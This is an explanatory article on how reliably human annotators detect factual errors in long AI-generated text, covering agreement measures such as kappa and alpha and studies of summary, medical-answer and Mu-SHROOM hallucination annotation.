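# How reliable human annotators are at finding factual errors in long AI-generated text

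## What annotators are asked to do, and what agreement measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent prose that sometimes contains factual errors, or statements that are false according to evidence about the world. Researchers also use a broader term, hallucination, for false or unsupported content in a model's output. To measure how often a model makes such errors, they usually ask people, known as annotators, to read a sample of its outputs and label what is wrong.

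After researchers settle any conflicts between annotators, the final labels become the reference labels. They count these labels to calculate published error rates and, less visibly, to score automatic detectors. Today the detector is often an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label another model's output. If annotators overlook errors, the error rate comes out too low, and a detector that correctly flags an overlooked error is penalized for a false alarm.

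Factual errors are hard to find in long outputs. A biography or research summary of a few hundred words can contain dozens of claims, most of them true, and the annotator has to notice the doubtful ones and look them up. Researchers therefore often have two or more people label the same text and report how often they agree.

### The unit of judgement

Take an invented answer to a question about Marie Curie:

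> Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel. In 1911 she won a second Nobel Prize, again in Physics, for the discovery of polonium and radium. On the morning of the 1911 ceremony she ate breakfast alone.

The first sentence is true. The second contains a factual error because the 1911 prize was in Chemistry. An annotator is unlikely to find a record showing whether the breakfast happened.

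An annotator who judges the whole response gives it one label, "contains an error". This is quick, but a response with one error gets the same label as a response with twenty. An annotator who judges each sentence gives three labels. One of them is "false", and it applies to the correct year and the correct discovery in that sentence as well as the wrong field.

Some studies split each sentence further into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The Curie paragraph contains about eight: she shared the 1903 physics prize, Pierre shared it, Becquerel shared it, she won a prize in 1911, it was her second, it was in Physics, it was for polonium and radium, and she ate breakfast alone. Six are true, one is false and one is unverifiable. Splitting the text takes judgement, so another person might add "Pierre was her husband" and get nine.

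The finest unit is the span, a marked stretch of words. Here the error fits into one of the 45 words, "Physics". A second annotator might mark "again in Physics", finding the same error but drawing different boundaries around it. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that a common way to compare spans is to treat one annotator's spans as correct and compute the other's F1 score, which combines the share of marked spans that match with the share of correct spans found. These two annotators score 0 if only exact matches count and 0.5 if overlapping words count.

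So one mistake gives an error rate of 100% by response, 33% by sentence, about 13% by atomic fact or 2% by word. All four figures are correct, but a reader can't compare two studies without knowing which unit each one used.

### The evidence allowed

The label also depends on which sources the annotator may use. Suppose the model wrote the Curie paragraph as a summary of a magazine profile, and the profile mistakenly lists the 1911 prize as Physics and never mentions Becquerel. An annotator who may use only the profile has to accept "Physics" and mark "Becquerel" as unsupported. This annotator is judging faithfulness, which means whether the output contains only claims that a given source supports, even if the source is wrong. An annotator who used Wikipedia instead would mark "Physics" as an error and accept "Becquerel".

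Searching the open web lets annotators check more claims but also adds noise. A patient annotator might find a letter that describes the breakfast, while a hurried one might land on a page that repeats the Physics mistake. Even careful annotators can disagree because they read different pages. An annotator working only from memory may recall that Curie was a physicist and miss the error.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) generalizes this dependence. Any definition of hallucination must specify a reference world (what counts as true for the task), which parts of that world the model can access, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. In summarization, the source document usually takes precedence. When a system retrieves documents before answering, those documents may override what the model learned in training.

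Many studies leave parts of the annotation task undefined. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Faithfulness to the input was by far the most common standard. Only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge, and in eleven the standard was unclear. Definitions were also vague about whether a hallucination must contradict the evidence or only lack support in it. The breakfast sentence is a hallucination under only one of these readings, so without a rule for it, even careful, skilled annotators will disagree.

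### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they match. But people who label at random also match some of the time, at a rate that depends on the number of categories and how often each is used. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), point out that two people choosing at random between two equally likely categories agree on half the items, and between three categories on a third. If 95% of the items belong in one category and both people use it at that rate, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

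Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for two annotators, is

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the room for improvement over chance, and the top is how much of that room the annotators filled. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything below chance gives a negative number.

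In both of the invented studies below, two annotators read the same 100 sentences and mark the ones that contain a factual error. They disagree on 16 sentences, eight marked only by the first annotator and eight only by the second.

| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark an error | 2 | 42 |
| Both clear the sentence | 82 | 42 |
| Only one marks an error | 16 | 16 |
| Observed agreement (Po) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
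| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the rare-error study, each annotator marks 10 sentences and clears 90. If they worked independently, the chance that both would mark a given sentence is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and the chance that both would clear it is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. In the common-error study, each annotator marks 50 sentences and clears 50, so Pe is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68.

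The counts help explain the difference between the two kappas. When errors are rare and each annotator marks 10 of 100 sentences, random marking would produce about one sentence that both mark and 81 that neither marks. The annotators had two and 82. When errors are common and each annotator marks 50 of 100, random marking would produce about 25 of each, and the annotators had 42 of each. Among the sentences that at least one annotator marked, both marked 2 of 18 when errors were rare and 42 of 58 when they were common. On a widely used verbal scale, the first kappa counts as "slight" agreement and the second as "substantial", although James warns that the cut-offs on such scales are not universally accepted.

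Other coefficients estimate chance agreement slightly differently. Fleiss' kappa, for several annotators, estimates Pe from everyone's pooled labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each person's own marking rate. The difference matters when one annotator marks more errors than another. If the same person had made all 16 of the lone marks in the rare-error study, Cohen's kappa would rise to 0.17, while the pooled calculation would stay at 0.11. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with missing labels and with ratings on a scale, which makes it popular when not everyone labels everything. For two annotators and simple categories, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, although James describes them as equivalent. Alpha pools the labels and corrects for sample size, and it gives 0.12 and 0.68 for the two studies above.

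Statisticians disagree about whether the low score for rare errors is a fault in kappa. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), the statistician Kilem Gwet objects that the usual calculation of chance agreement treats every label as if the annotator had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues (2002) attribute such low scores to the data, because high reliability is hard to reach on any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, is about 0.80 for the rare-error study and 0.68 for the other, which reverses their order under kappa.

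For factual errors, the low kappa seems more useful than the high AC1. The annotators' task is to find false sentences, and these two mostly flagged different ones. AC1 is high because both marked the same 82 sentences as accurate, which takes little skill if most sentences are.

However, kappa is unstable when errors are this rare. If the annotators had shared one mark instead of two, with the 16 splits unchanged, kappa would be 0.02. With three shared marks, it would be 0.18. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, kappa for one quality was −0.11, even though the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. The sample was 28 legal issues, nearly all of which received the same rating. A kappa for rare errors should be reported with a confidence interval, or at least the raw counts.

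The same annotators reading the same text can also get quite different kappas depending on whether researchers ask them to label whole responses, sentences or atomic facts. This is because a whole response is more likely to contain an error than a sentence, and a sentence is more likely to contain one than an atomic fact.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose 12 of the 100 sentences contain errors, and both annotators mark only the same four of them. They agree on every sentence, so kappa is 1, but their annotator recall, the share of real errors they marked, is 33%. Artstein and Poesio illustrate the general point with two witnesses to an event, who can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

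Two annotators could easily miss the same error in model output because both find a confident sentence plausible and neither looks it up. Tight deadlines can make this worse. James notes that they encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement for the wrong reasons.

Low agreement is also ambiguous. If 10 of 100 sentences contain errors, and one annotator marks exactly those ten while another marks only two of them, kappa is about 0.31. That looks poor, yet the first annotator has made no mistakes. If a third annotator misses as many errors as the second and a majority vote decides the labels, the vote will reject most of the errors the first annotator found.

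Agreement is still worth measuring, because if annotators can't apply a scheme consistently, some of them are wrong or the scheme doesn't fit the text. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) review 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They make the usual point that validity requires reliability, but reliability does not guarantee validity. They also collect estimates of how many labels are wrong in well-known datasets, including about 6% for the test portion of CoNLL-2003, which labels names of people and places, and about 24% for TACRED, which labels relations between entities. Neither dataset concerns factual errors in model output, but both were standard benchmarks for years.

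### Three ways of checking the labels

The most familiar check is adjudication, a later step that resolves conflicting labels. An expert can reread each case, the researchers can take a majority vote, or a statistical model can weight annotators by their estimated reliability. A majority vote takes little work but adds no new evidence. Klie and colleagues found majority voting in most cases and only three datasets that reported the statistical method.

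Even a careful adjudicator who sees only the conflicts will miss any error that both annotators overlooked. In the rare-error study, the adjudicator would see 16 sentences and none of the 82 that both annotators cleared. The number of errors in those 82 can be estimated with a method ecologists use to count fish, which is to catch them twice and see how many turn up both times. Each annotator marked 10 errors, and two of these were the same. If every mark was correct and the annotators worked independently, that suggests 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 errors in total. They found 18 between them, so about 32 would remain in the cleared sentences. This estimate is very rough because it relies on generous assumptions and only two shared marks. Some of the lone marks are surely false alarms, which would lower the estimate, while a tendency to miss the same errors would raise it. For the common-error study,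 the same calculation gives about 60 errors, of which 58 have at least one mark.

Known-answer items test more directly whether annotators miss errors in the items they mark as correct. Researchers hide items whose correct labels they already know among the others and check how each annotator labels them. This measures accuracy without a second annotator, provided the known labels are right and the hidden errors are about as hard to spot as natural ones. Planted errors may well be easier to spot. If only two of 20 hidden items contain errors, an annotator who marks everything as correct scores 90%, so researchers need to include enough items with errors to measure recall separately.

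The third check is to have annotators save the evidence for each label, such as a link and the passage that confirms or contradicts the claim. Another person can then audit any label, including a clearance that everybody agreed on. In the Curie example, a saved passage about the 1911 prize would say Chemistry, so an auditor could spot a wrong clearance in seconds. Saving evidence is slow, and it helps least with unverifiable claims, where the annotator can only record a search that found nothing. A citation can also point to a bad source, but the auditor can see that, which wouldn't be possible with only a label.

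### What published studies disclose

To judge the labels in a published study, a reader needs to know at least what the annotators were told, what they saw on screen, who they were and how well they agreed. Two surveys have counted how often papers report these things.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) started with 9,172 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. Filters left 1,891 that appeared to study long-form generation and include human evaluation. The team coded 284 of these by hand, all from 2024 and 2025, against 20 reporting criteria, and used a language model to extend the analysis to the rest. The survey by Schmidtová and colleagues is smaller but more relevant here, because all 64 evaluations it covers concern hallucination.

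| Share of studies reporting | Mei and colleagues (284 papers) | Schmidtová and colleagues (64 evaluations) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for annotators | 52% | 72% |
| Annotation interface | 28% | 47% |
| Annotator background | 71% (any demographic detail) | 78% (type of annotator); 70% (specialty) |
| Agreement result | 46% | 58% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. Mei and colleagues checked whether a paper shared code for the interface or an image of it, whereas Schmidtová and colleagues counted even vague descriptions of it and found fewer than ten screenshots. The hallucination survey also favoured papers that mention hallucination and human evaluation often, which may describe their methods more fully than most.

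Both sets of rates are lenient, because a paper got credit for any mention of a point. In the hallucination survey, 46 evaluations had some form of guidelines, but only six gave examples, which would show annotators how to handle a sentence like the one about breakfast. In the larger survey, the typical paper met seven of the 20 criteria, 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the labels, and 17% reported how many items were used to calculate the agreement score.

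The larger survey's own labels are also imperfect. Mei and colleagues required the language model's coding to be at least 75% accurate against the human coders'. The model reached 78% on whether a paper reports agreement, but only 50% on guidelines, 71% on the interface and 58% on demographics, so the rates for those three come only from the hand-coded papers. The human coders themselves were tested on five papers. On yes-or-no questions they matched the lead authors' consensus 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, although an example paragraph later in the same paper gives 73% and 0.54. That is moderate reliability for a fairly mechanical task, and differences of a few percentage points between criteria probably mean little.

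Published agreement scores may overstate how well annotators usually agree. Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20 of the 37 hallucination evaluations that reported it, medium in 15 and low in two. Rare errors pull kappa down even when annotators are careful, so one would expect more low scores. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers who found poor agreement may have chosen not to report it.

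## Summaries: rating or ranking, whole text or single clauses

Two experiments on summaries did report low agreement scores, because they were designed to study agreement. One compared rating summaries with ranking them, and the other compared judging a whole summary with judging each clause. In both, annotators checked a summary against its source document, so the labels measure faithfulness to that document rather than truth.

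### Rating and ranking news summaries

Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, took 100 articles from each of two news collections: CNN/DM, where summaries typically have three sentences, and XSum, where they have one. Four systems from 2019 and 2020 (BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM) summarized every article, which gave 400 summaries per collection.

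The annotators were 350 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. All had an approval rate of at least 98% on earlier work and lived in English-speaking countries. Three workers judged each block of five articles and their 20 summaries. A block took about 20 minutes and paid $5, and no worker could do more than two.

In the rating version, workers scored how factually consistent each summary was with the article, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). In the ranking version, known as best-worst scaling, they saw the four summaries of an article together and picked the most and least consistent.

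In best-worst scaling, a worker picks the best and worst items from a small set. If the worker picks A as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D, then A beats the other three, and B and C beat D. Those two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) score each item by the share of times people chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. They had people judge how positive 3,207 English words and phrases were, and best-worst scaling gave more repeatable scores than a nine-point scale with the same number of annotations. When people rated a word a second time on the nine-point scale, they changed their score in 37% of cases.

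For factual consistency, the advantage depended on the collection. The last two rows of the table show changes that Tang and colleagues made to the two methods.

| | CNN/DM: alpha | CNN/DM: split-half reliability | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Ratings on a 10-point scale | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
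| Best-worst scaling with value learning | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

An alpha of 0.04 means workers' ratings of individual CNN/DM summaries agreed barely more than they would by chance. Workers gave most of these summaries a 4 or a 5, so there was little variation for them to agree about. Tang and colleagues suggest that best-worst scaling did better because it forced workers to separate summaries they would otherwise have given the same score.

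That explanation is hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) also compared rating with ranking on CNN/DM, but for coherence and repetition. Ranking gave a higher alpha than rating for coherence (0.43 against 0.22) but a lower one for repetition (0.18 against 0.27). Most summaries had no repetition, and Steen and Markert suspect that workers who had to rank them without ties chose more or less arbitrarily. The workers ranking for consistency faced the same problem, since they were told to choose even if all four summaries were equally consistent. Their agreement may reflect real differences in consistency, but they could also have agreed by favouring whichever summary read best.

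Tang and colleagues also report that workers disagreed on 75% of CNN/DM summaries under best-worst scaling, against 88% under ratings. This comparison favors best-worst scaling, which allows only three outcomes for a summary (best, worst or neither), while the rating scale has five. Three people choosing at random would disagree on about 84% of summaries under best-worst scaling, so 75% is a modest improvement on guessing.

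Alpha may be a poor measure for best-worst scaling. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) points out that annotators should disagree about two nearly equal items, because their disagreement gives the items similar scores.

### Stable rankings from unstable labels

Split-half reliability measures whether the systems would be scored the same way if the study were repeated. Steen and Markert divide the judgements at random into two halves that share neither annotators nor documents. They average each system's scores within each half, correlate the two sets of averages, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times. A value of 1 means that the systems always have the same relative positions in both halves.

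Two halves of the data can rank systems similarly even when alpha is low, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual labels. On CNN/DM, a single rating typically differed from its system's average by about one point. Each half had about 150 ratings per system, so if the ratings were independent, averaging would divide that noise by the square root of 150, or about 12, to roughly 0.08 points. The best and worst systems were only 0.16 points apart, so the two halves often ranked the systems differently. On XSum, the uncertainty in each average was slightly larger, at about 0.11 points, but the best and worst systems were 0.64 points apart.

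Individual labels were noisy throughout. When 43 workers repeated 860 annotations a week later, their ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points, nearly six times the gap between the best and worst CNN/DM systems.

Even the high split-half figures may be weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because each is a correlation across only four systems. On XSum, BERTSUM scored 2.79 and the other three scored between 3.29 and 3.43. If a second study produced the same averages but with the top three systems in reverse order, the correlation would still be 0.92. On CNN/DM, best-worst scaling singled out BART as the best system, and reversing the order of the other three would still give a correlation of 0.88, which is the reliability in the table. So the workers may have reliably identified little more than one unusual system in each collection.

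Tang and colleagues tried to improve the ranking with a protocol called value learning. The worker picks the best and worst summaries as before, and also scores the difference between them on a three-point scale. The final ranking uses a weighted sum, so a choice between similar summaries can count for less than a clear one. Alpha on CNN/DM rose from 0.16 to 0.29, the largest gain from either change, though agreement about individual summaries was still weak.

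Weak agreement on single summaries may not matter much to a researcher who only wants to know which system is most faithful. Steen and Markert find that, on a fixed budget, collecting one judgement for each of many summaries ranks systems more reliably than collecting several for each of a few. But a researcher who needs reference labels to test a detector has to know whether each summary contains an error. One label per summary leaves no other label to check it against. Best-worst scaling doesn't answer the question, because annotators choose a best summary even if all four contain errors. This may be one reason ranking is still unusual. Mei and colleagues found rank-based tasks in 3% of the papers they coded by hand, while 26% used yes-or-no judgements and 22% used agree-disagree scales.

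### Judging clause by clause

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found only 44 in which people had evaluated the summaries. In 37 of the 44, annotators judged the whole summary at once. In 33, several annotators judged each summary, but only 12 papers reported how well the annotators agreed. Mei and colleagues found that 51% of more recent papers with several annotators reported agreement, which suggests some improvement, although their survey also covers other tasks.

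The experiment used 120 summaries, some written by people and the rest by BART and other systems of the period. Half were plot summaries of science fiction stories of about 5,200 words, taken from SQuALITY, and half were summaries of biomedical articles of about 3,100 words, taken from PubMed. Three annotators scored each summary as a whole. Krishna and colleagues also split the sentences into clauses at conjunctions and punctuation, and three annotators judged each clause.

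For each clause, the annotator answered yes if the source supported everything in it, and no if the source contradicted it or didn't mention it. In one example from the guidelines, a character named Lemuel knocks down Retief in the summary, but Retief knocks down Lemuel in the story, so the answer is no. The summary's score is the percentage of clauses marked yes. A clause can contain several pieces of information, unlike the atomic facts used later for biographies.

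Krishna and colleagues measured consistency by taking the standard deviation of the annotators' scores for each summary on a 100-point scale, then averaging it over the summaries. The average was 18.5 for whole-summary judgements and 6.8 for clause judgements on SQuALITY, and 11.8 and 7.3 on PubMed. For PubMed summaries from systems that they had prevented from copying long runs of words, it was 11.7 and 9.3.

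The whole-summary and clause judgements came from different people using different scales, which may explain some of the difference between the results. For SQuALITY, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study, whose annotators had helped create the dataset and used a 1-to-100 scale. For PubMed, three new annotators, two of them with doctorates in biomedical fields, rated whole summaries on a short scale. Krishna and colleagues deliberately used separate groups for PubMed so that judging clauses first would not influence the overall ratings.

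A bigger problem is that averaging many yes-or-no answers makes scores similar almost automatically. A summary of this length probably has 20 to 25 clauses. If annotators tossed a coin for each of 25 clauses, their scores would cluster around 50 with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The overall ratings from experienced readers of biomedical papers were more spread out than that. Annotators can also give the same score without agreeing on any error. If one rejects clauses 1 to 5 of 25 and another rejects clauses 6 to 10, both score the summary 80 out of 100 and the spread is zero.

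Agreement on the individual clauses, which Krishna and colleagues report in an appendix, is better evidence. For SQuALITY, Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 and all three annotators gave the same answer on 82% of clauses. For PubMed, the figures were 0.53 and 74%. Agreement was therefore clearly above chance, and the annotators mostly rejected the same clauses. The labels also show where each problem is, unlike an overall score.

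Both methods put the systems in the same order, but clause judgements made the averages more precise. They also narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlation between automatic metrics and human scores. On PubMed, the average width fell from 0.35 to 0.15.

### Labelling half a summary

Judging every clause is expensive, so Krishna and colleagues tested whether a random sample would be enough. They drew samples from the existing labels, with a different sample for each annotator. When they used half the clauses, the ranking of summaries had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking from all the clauses. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so roughly 89% to 94% of pairs of summaries kept their order. The rankings are similar partly because the sampled labels are also in the full set.

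The drawback was a 30% to 40% larger spread between annotators. On PubMed, when annotators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, the spread was larger than for whole-summary ratings.

Sampling is much less suitable for finding rare errors. If a summary has one false clause, an annotator who reads half the clauses has a 50% chance of not seeing it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial annotation may struggle with summaries that contain very few errors, but say this was not a concern for the systems of the time, which made many errors.

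### Highlighting the source

An annotator checking a summary of a 5,000-word story has to find the passage that confirms or contradicts each clause, and highlighting the likely passages could help. Krishna and colleagues first compared eight automatic methods for finding these passages, using 125 summary clauses for which they had marked the best supporting sentences by hand. The best method, SuperPAL, had the right sentence among its top three suggestions 61% of the time.

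They then put known errors in 50 clauses of human-written SQuALITY summaries by swapping a name or adding a negation, and mixed these with 50 unaltered clauses. Annotators saw either no highlights, SuperPAL's highlights, or highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

| | No highlights | SuperPAL's highlights | Passages chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
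| Median seconds per clause | 41.4 | 48.2 | 40.4 |
| Median seconds, first five clauses | 115.6 | 84.6 | 60.4 |

Even hand-chosen highlights made no difference to accuracy. They saved time at the start, but after a few clauses the annotators knew the story well enough to find the relevant passages themselves. In a questionnaire about model-written summaries, four of five annotators said that highlights were only sometimes useful. Nearly all said they needed to read the whole source, and most also searched it for keywords. Highlights helped least when a clause was wrong, because no passage supports a false clause and the annotator has to search the rest of the document before rejecting it. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend that annotators read the full source rather than rely on highlights alone.

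### Who was judging, and what they missed

Of all the tests in the two studies, the highlighting test also comes closest to measuring accuracy, and 93% is a good result. But if all the mistakes on the 100 clauses were missed errors, annotator recall would be 86%. The test also used errors planted in human-written text rather than errors made by a model. Neither study had an answer key for the model-written summaries, so we can't tell from a low spread or a high kappa how many errors every annotator missed. A later section describes story summaries where annotators agreed and still missed errors.

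Results depend heavily on who the annotators are. Before the main experiment, Krishna and colleagues gave candidates a similar test, using SQuALITY summaries with planted errors in half the clauses. Mechanical Turk workers with Amazon's "Master's" qualification got 62% right, against 50% for guessing, with a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, got 90% right with a kappa of 0.71.

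This makes the low alphas in the news experiment harder to interpret. Its workers also came from Mechanical Turk, and although a news article is much shorter than a SQuALITY story, Tang and colleagues did not compare the workers' answers with expert labels. Some of the disagreement may have come from workers who couldn't, or didn't, check the article carefully, rather than from the rating scale.

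Higher agreement among crowd workers would not have settled the matter either. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports alphas for SummEval, a collection of human ratings of news summaries. Crowd workers agreed moderately with each other on every quality, at 0.48 to 0.51, and experts reached 0.80 on factual consistency. Alpha between the two groups was never above 0.25, so the crowd workers, though fairly consistent, were apparently judging something different from the experts.

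### A test with newer models

All the machine-written summaries in the two experiments came from systems of 2022 or earlier, before today's chatbots. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test for modern text, though it uses medical answers rather than summaries, and its models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, have since been superseded. Six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, a third of which were written by doctors, and three physicians judged each answer. The same physicians scored answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence, so differences between annotators do not complicate this comparison as they do the earlier one.

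Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32, presumably because it can be hard to judge whether a sentence is relevant without considering the rest of the answer. Judging sentences took nearly twice as long, about 460 seconds per answer compared with 239, even though the physicians judged no more than six sentences from each answer.

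The rise in agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from the number of categories alone, ignoring how often annotators use each one. Both invented studies in the previous section would score 0.68 on this measure, including the one where annotators mostly flagged different errors. Because the physicians marked almost every sentence correct, kappa was likely to be high whether or not they agreed on the few errors.

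Correctness scores also differed depending on whether whole answers or single sentences were judged. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers written by doctors scored 0.78 as a whole and 0.99 by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the whole-answer score was unfairly low because these answers were short and physicians may have mistaken brevity for inaccuracy. The sentence score may also have been too high, since they acknowledge that sentence-level labels may miss problems that arise between sentences, such as those involving dosages. Without reference labels, the agreement scores can't show which explanation is right.

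## Question answering: marking errors or rewriting the answer

The physicians in that experiment judged sentences that the researchers had already separated. When annotators have to pick out the false words themselves, they can find the same error but mark different words. Annotators marked errors this way in Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 dataset of questions and model-written answers in 14 languages. A later experiment reused its Chinese answers to test an alternative, in which annotators correct the answer and software records what they delete.

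### How Mu-SHROOM collected its labels

The organizers created Mu-SHROOM for a competition in which 43 teams tested hallucination detectors on the same data. They picked 200 Wikipedia pages, wrote a question for each that could be answered from the page, and had various language models answer without seeing it. They kept answers that were fluent and relevant but seemed to contain hallucinations. Because of this selection, the dataset can't show how often models make errors, and annotators could expect to find something wrong in most answers.

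Annotators marked the hallucinated spans and could consult any page of Wikipedia. In the Chinese portion, up to six people labelled each answer. The dataset has two labels for each token, a small unit of text such as a word or a Chinese character. The soft label is the share of annotators who marked the token, and the hard label records whether the majority marked it.

For an English question about when Chance the Rapper debuted, the model answered, "Chance the Rapper debuted in 2011." Six of 11 annotators marked "2011" (a soft label of 0.55), and one marked "debuted in" (0.09). Most likely, five people marked only the year, one marked "debuted in 2011" and five marked nothing. The hard label covers only "2011".

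A soft label of 0.55 is hard to interpret. The annotators may have disagreed about the question, since "debut" could refer to a first performance or a first release. Or the date may be plainly wrong and five people didn't check it. A detector trained to predict 0.55 learns how often people object to the date, not whether it is false. Soft predictions remain popular. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a successor competition for models that process images as well as text, in which some of the 27 teams built systems that estimate a probability of hallucination for each character.

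The organizers measured agreement by intersection over union, which is the amount of text both annotators marked divided by the amount at least one of them marked. The table applies this measure to the three likely responses to the Chance the Rapper answer, counting words for simplicity. The last column shows raw (observed) agreement over all six words.

| First annotator marks | Second annotator marks | Intersection over union | Raw agreement |
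|---|---|---|---|
| "2011" | "debuted in 2011" | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "2011" | nothing | 0 | 0.83 |
| "debuted in 2011" | nothing | 0 | 0.50 |

The first two annotators found the same error, but their overlap is only a third. Raw agreement is more misleading here because it rates the annotator who marked "2011" as closer to the one who missed the error than to the other one who found it. In a long answer with one short error, almost every word is unmarked, so raw agreement would be close to 1 for all three pairs of annotators.

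### Correcting the answer instead

*CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in the competition, prompted several language models in different roles to imitate a group of annotators. The paper called for an annotation scheme that handles disagreement better, and researchers at the same university, Central China Normal University, soon tested one.

In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the 150 test answers from the Chinese portion into ten sets of 15. Forty participants, with an average age of about 23, each corrected one set in a word processor that tracked their changes. Half checked facts with Google, and half used OpenAI's GPT-4o with a search function that listed its references. Each answer was rewritten four times, twice with each tool. Participants had to keep the original structure and style where possible,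 and could not paste text from either tool. Each set took about an hour, or four minutes per answer.

Liu and colleagues treated every deleted token as a detected hallucination. They ignored insertions when measuring agreement, and found no clear case in which someone had corrected an error only by adding words. For each token, they calculated agreement as

a = 1 − k(n − k) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

where n is the number of annotators and k is the number who deleted the token. The denominator is the number of possible pairs of annotators, and k(n − k) is the number of pairs in which one person deleted the token and the other kept it. So the formula gives the share of pairs that agree. With four annotators, a token scores 1 if all of them delete it or all keep it, 0.5 if they split three to one, and 0.33 if they split evenly. An answer's score is the average over its tokens, and the average over all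 answers was 79.61%.

The choice of tool made no significant difference. Participants with Google took 61.8 minutes and deleted 3,667 tokens on average, while those with GPT-4o took 61.1 minutes and deleted 3,442. But each group had only 20 people, and they varied a lot, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The reported standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about 17% fewer deletions with Google to 30% more. The experiment also didn't measure whether the corrections were right, so one tool could have led to more accurate answers without being detected.

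The 25 participants from computer science and related fields deleted fewer tokens than the 15 from other fields (3,246 against 4,068, p = 0.035). Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that most of the other participants had studied humanities and knew more about the history and art in many of the questions. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. This was one of six comparisons of tools and backgrounds, and the result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The answers also differed between sets, so one group may have received more text that needed deleting.

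Liu and colleagues also compared 91 closed questions, whose answers are definite lists of names or numbers, with 59 open ones, such as a request for the history of America. Participants inserted more text when correcting answers to open questions, but they didn't delete significantly more, and their agreement was not significantly lower.

### Rewriting compared with marking

The main claim is that annotators find more hallucinations and agree more with each other when they rewrite an answer than when they mark spans in it. This is based on a comparison with the labels that Mu-SHROOM's annotators had already assigned to the same 150 answers.

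| Tokens per answer labelled as hallucinated by | Marking spans | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of the annotators | 195 | 269 |
| At least three quarters | 87 | 226 |
| All annotators | 30 | 157 |

The gap is large, but the two groups differed in more than format. Different people did the two tasks, and those who marked spans had only Wikipedia to consult and worked through 20 answers rather than 15. Liu and colleagues chose Google and GPT-4o because they considered Wikipedia hard to search. Better tools could explain some or all of the extra deletions. Researchers could isolate the effect of format only by randomly assigning people to mark or rewrite the same answers with the same tool.

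The number of annotators matters too, particularly in the last row. If each person independently catches a false token 90% of the time, four people will all catch it 66% of the time, but six will all catch it only 53%. Rewriting's advantage at the strictest threshold therefore comes partly from having four annotators instead of up to six.

Counting deletions as errors can also count true statements as errors. In one example, the model's answer gives David Sandberg's first film as a director as "the 1993 film *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*", followed by a sentence about that film winning the Palme d'Or at Cannes. The participant changed the film to *Lights Out* (2016) and deleted the second sentence, which accounts for 21 of the 26 deleted words in the English translation. *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win the Palme d'Or. The sentence had to be removed because it no longer applied once the first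 one was corrected, but someone marking errors might reasonably have left it unmarked.

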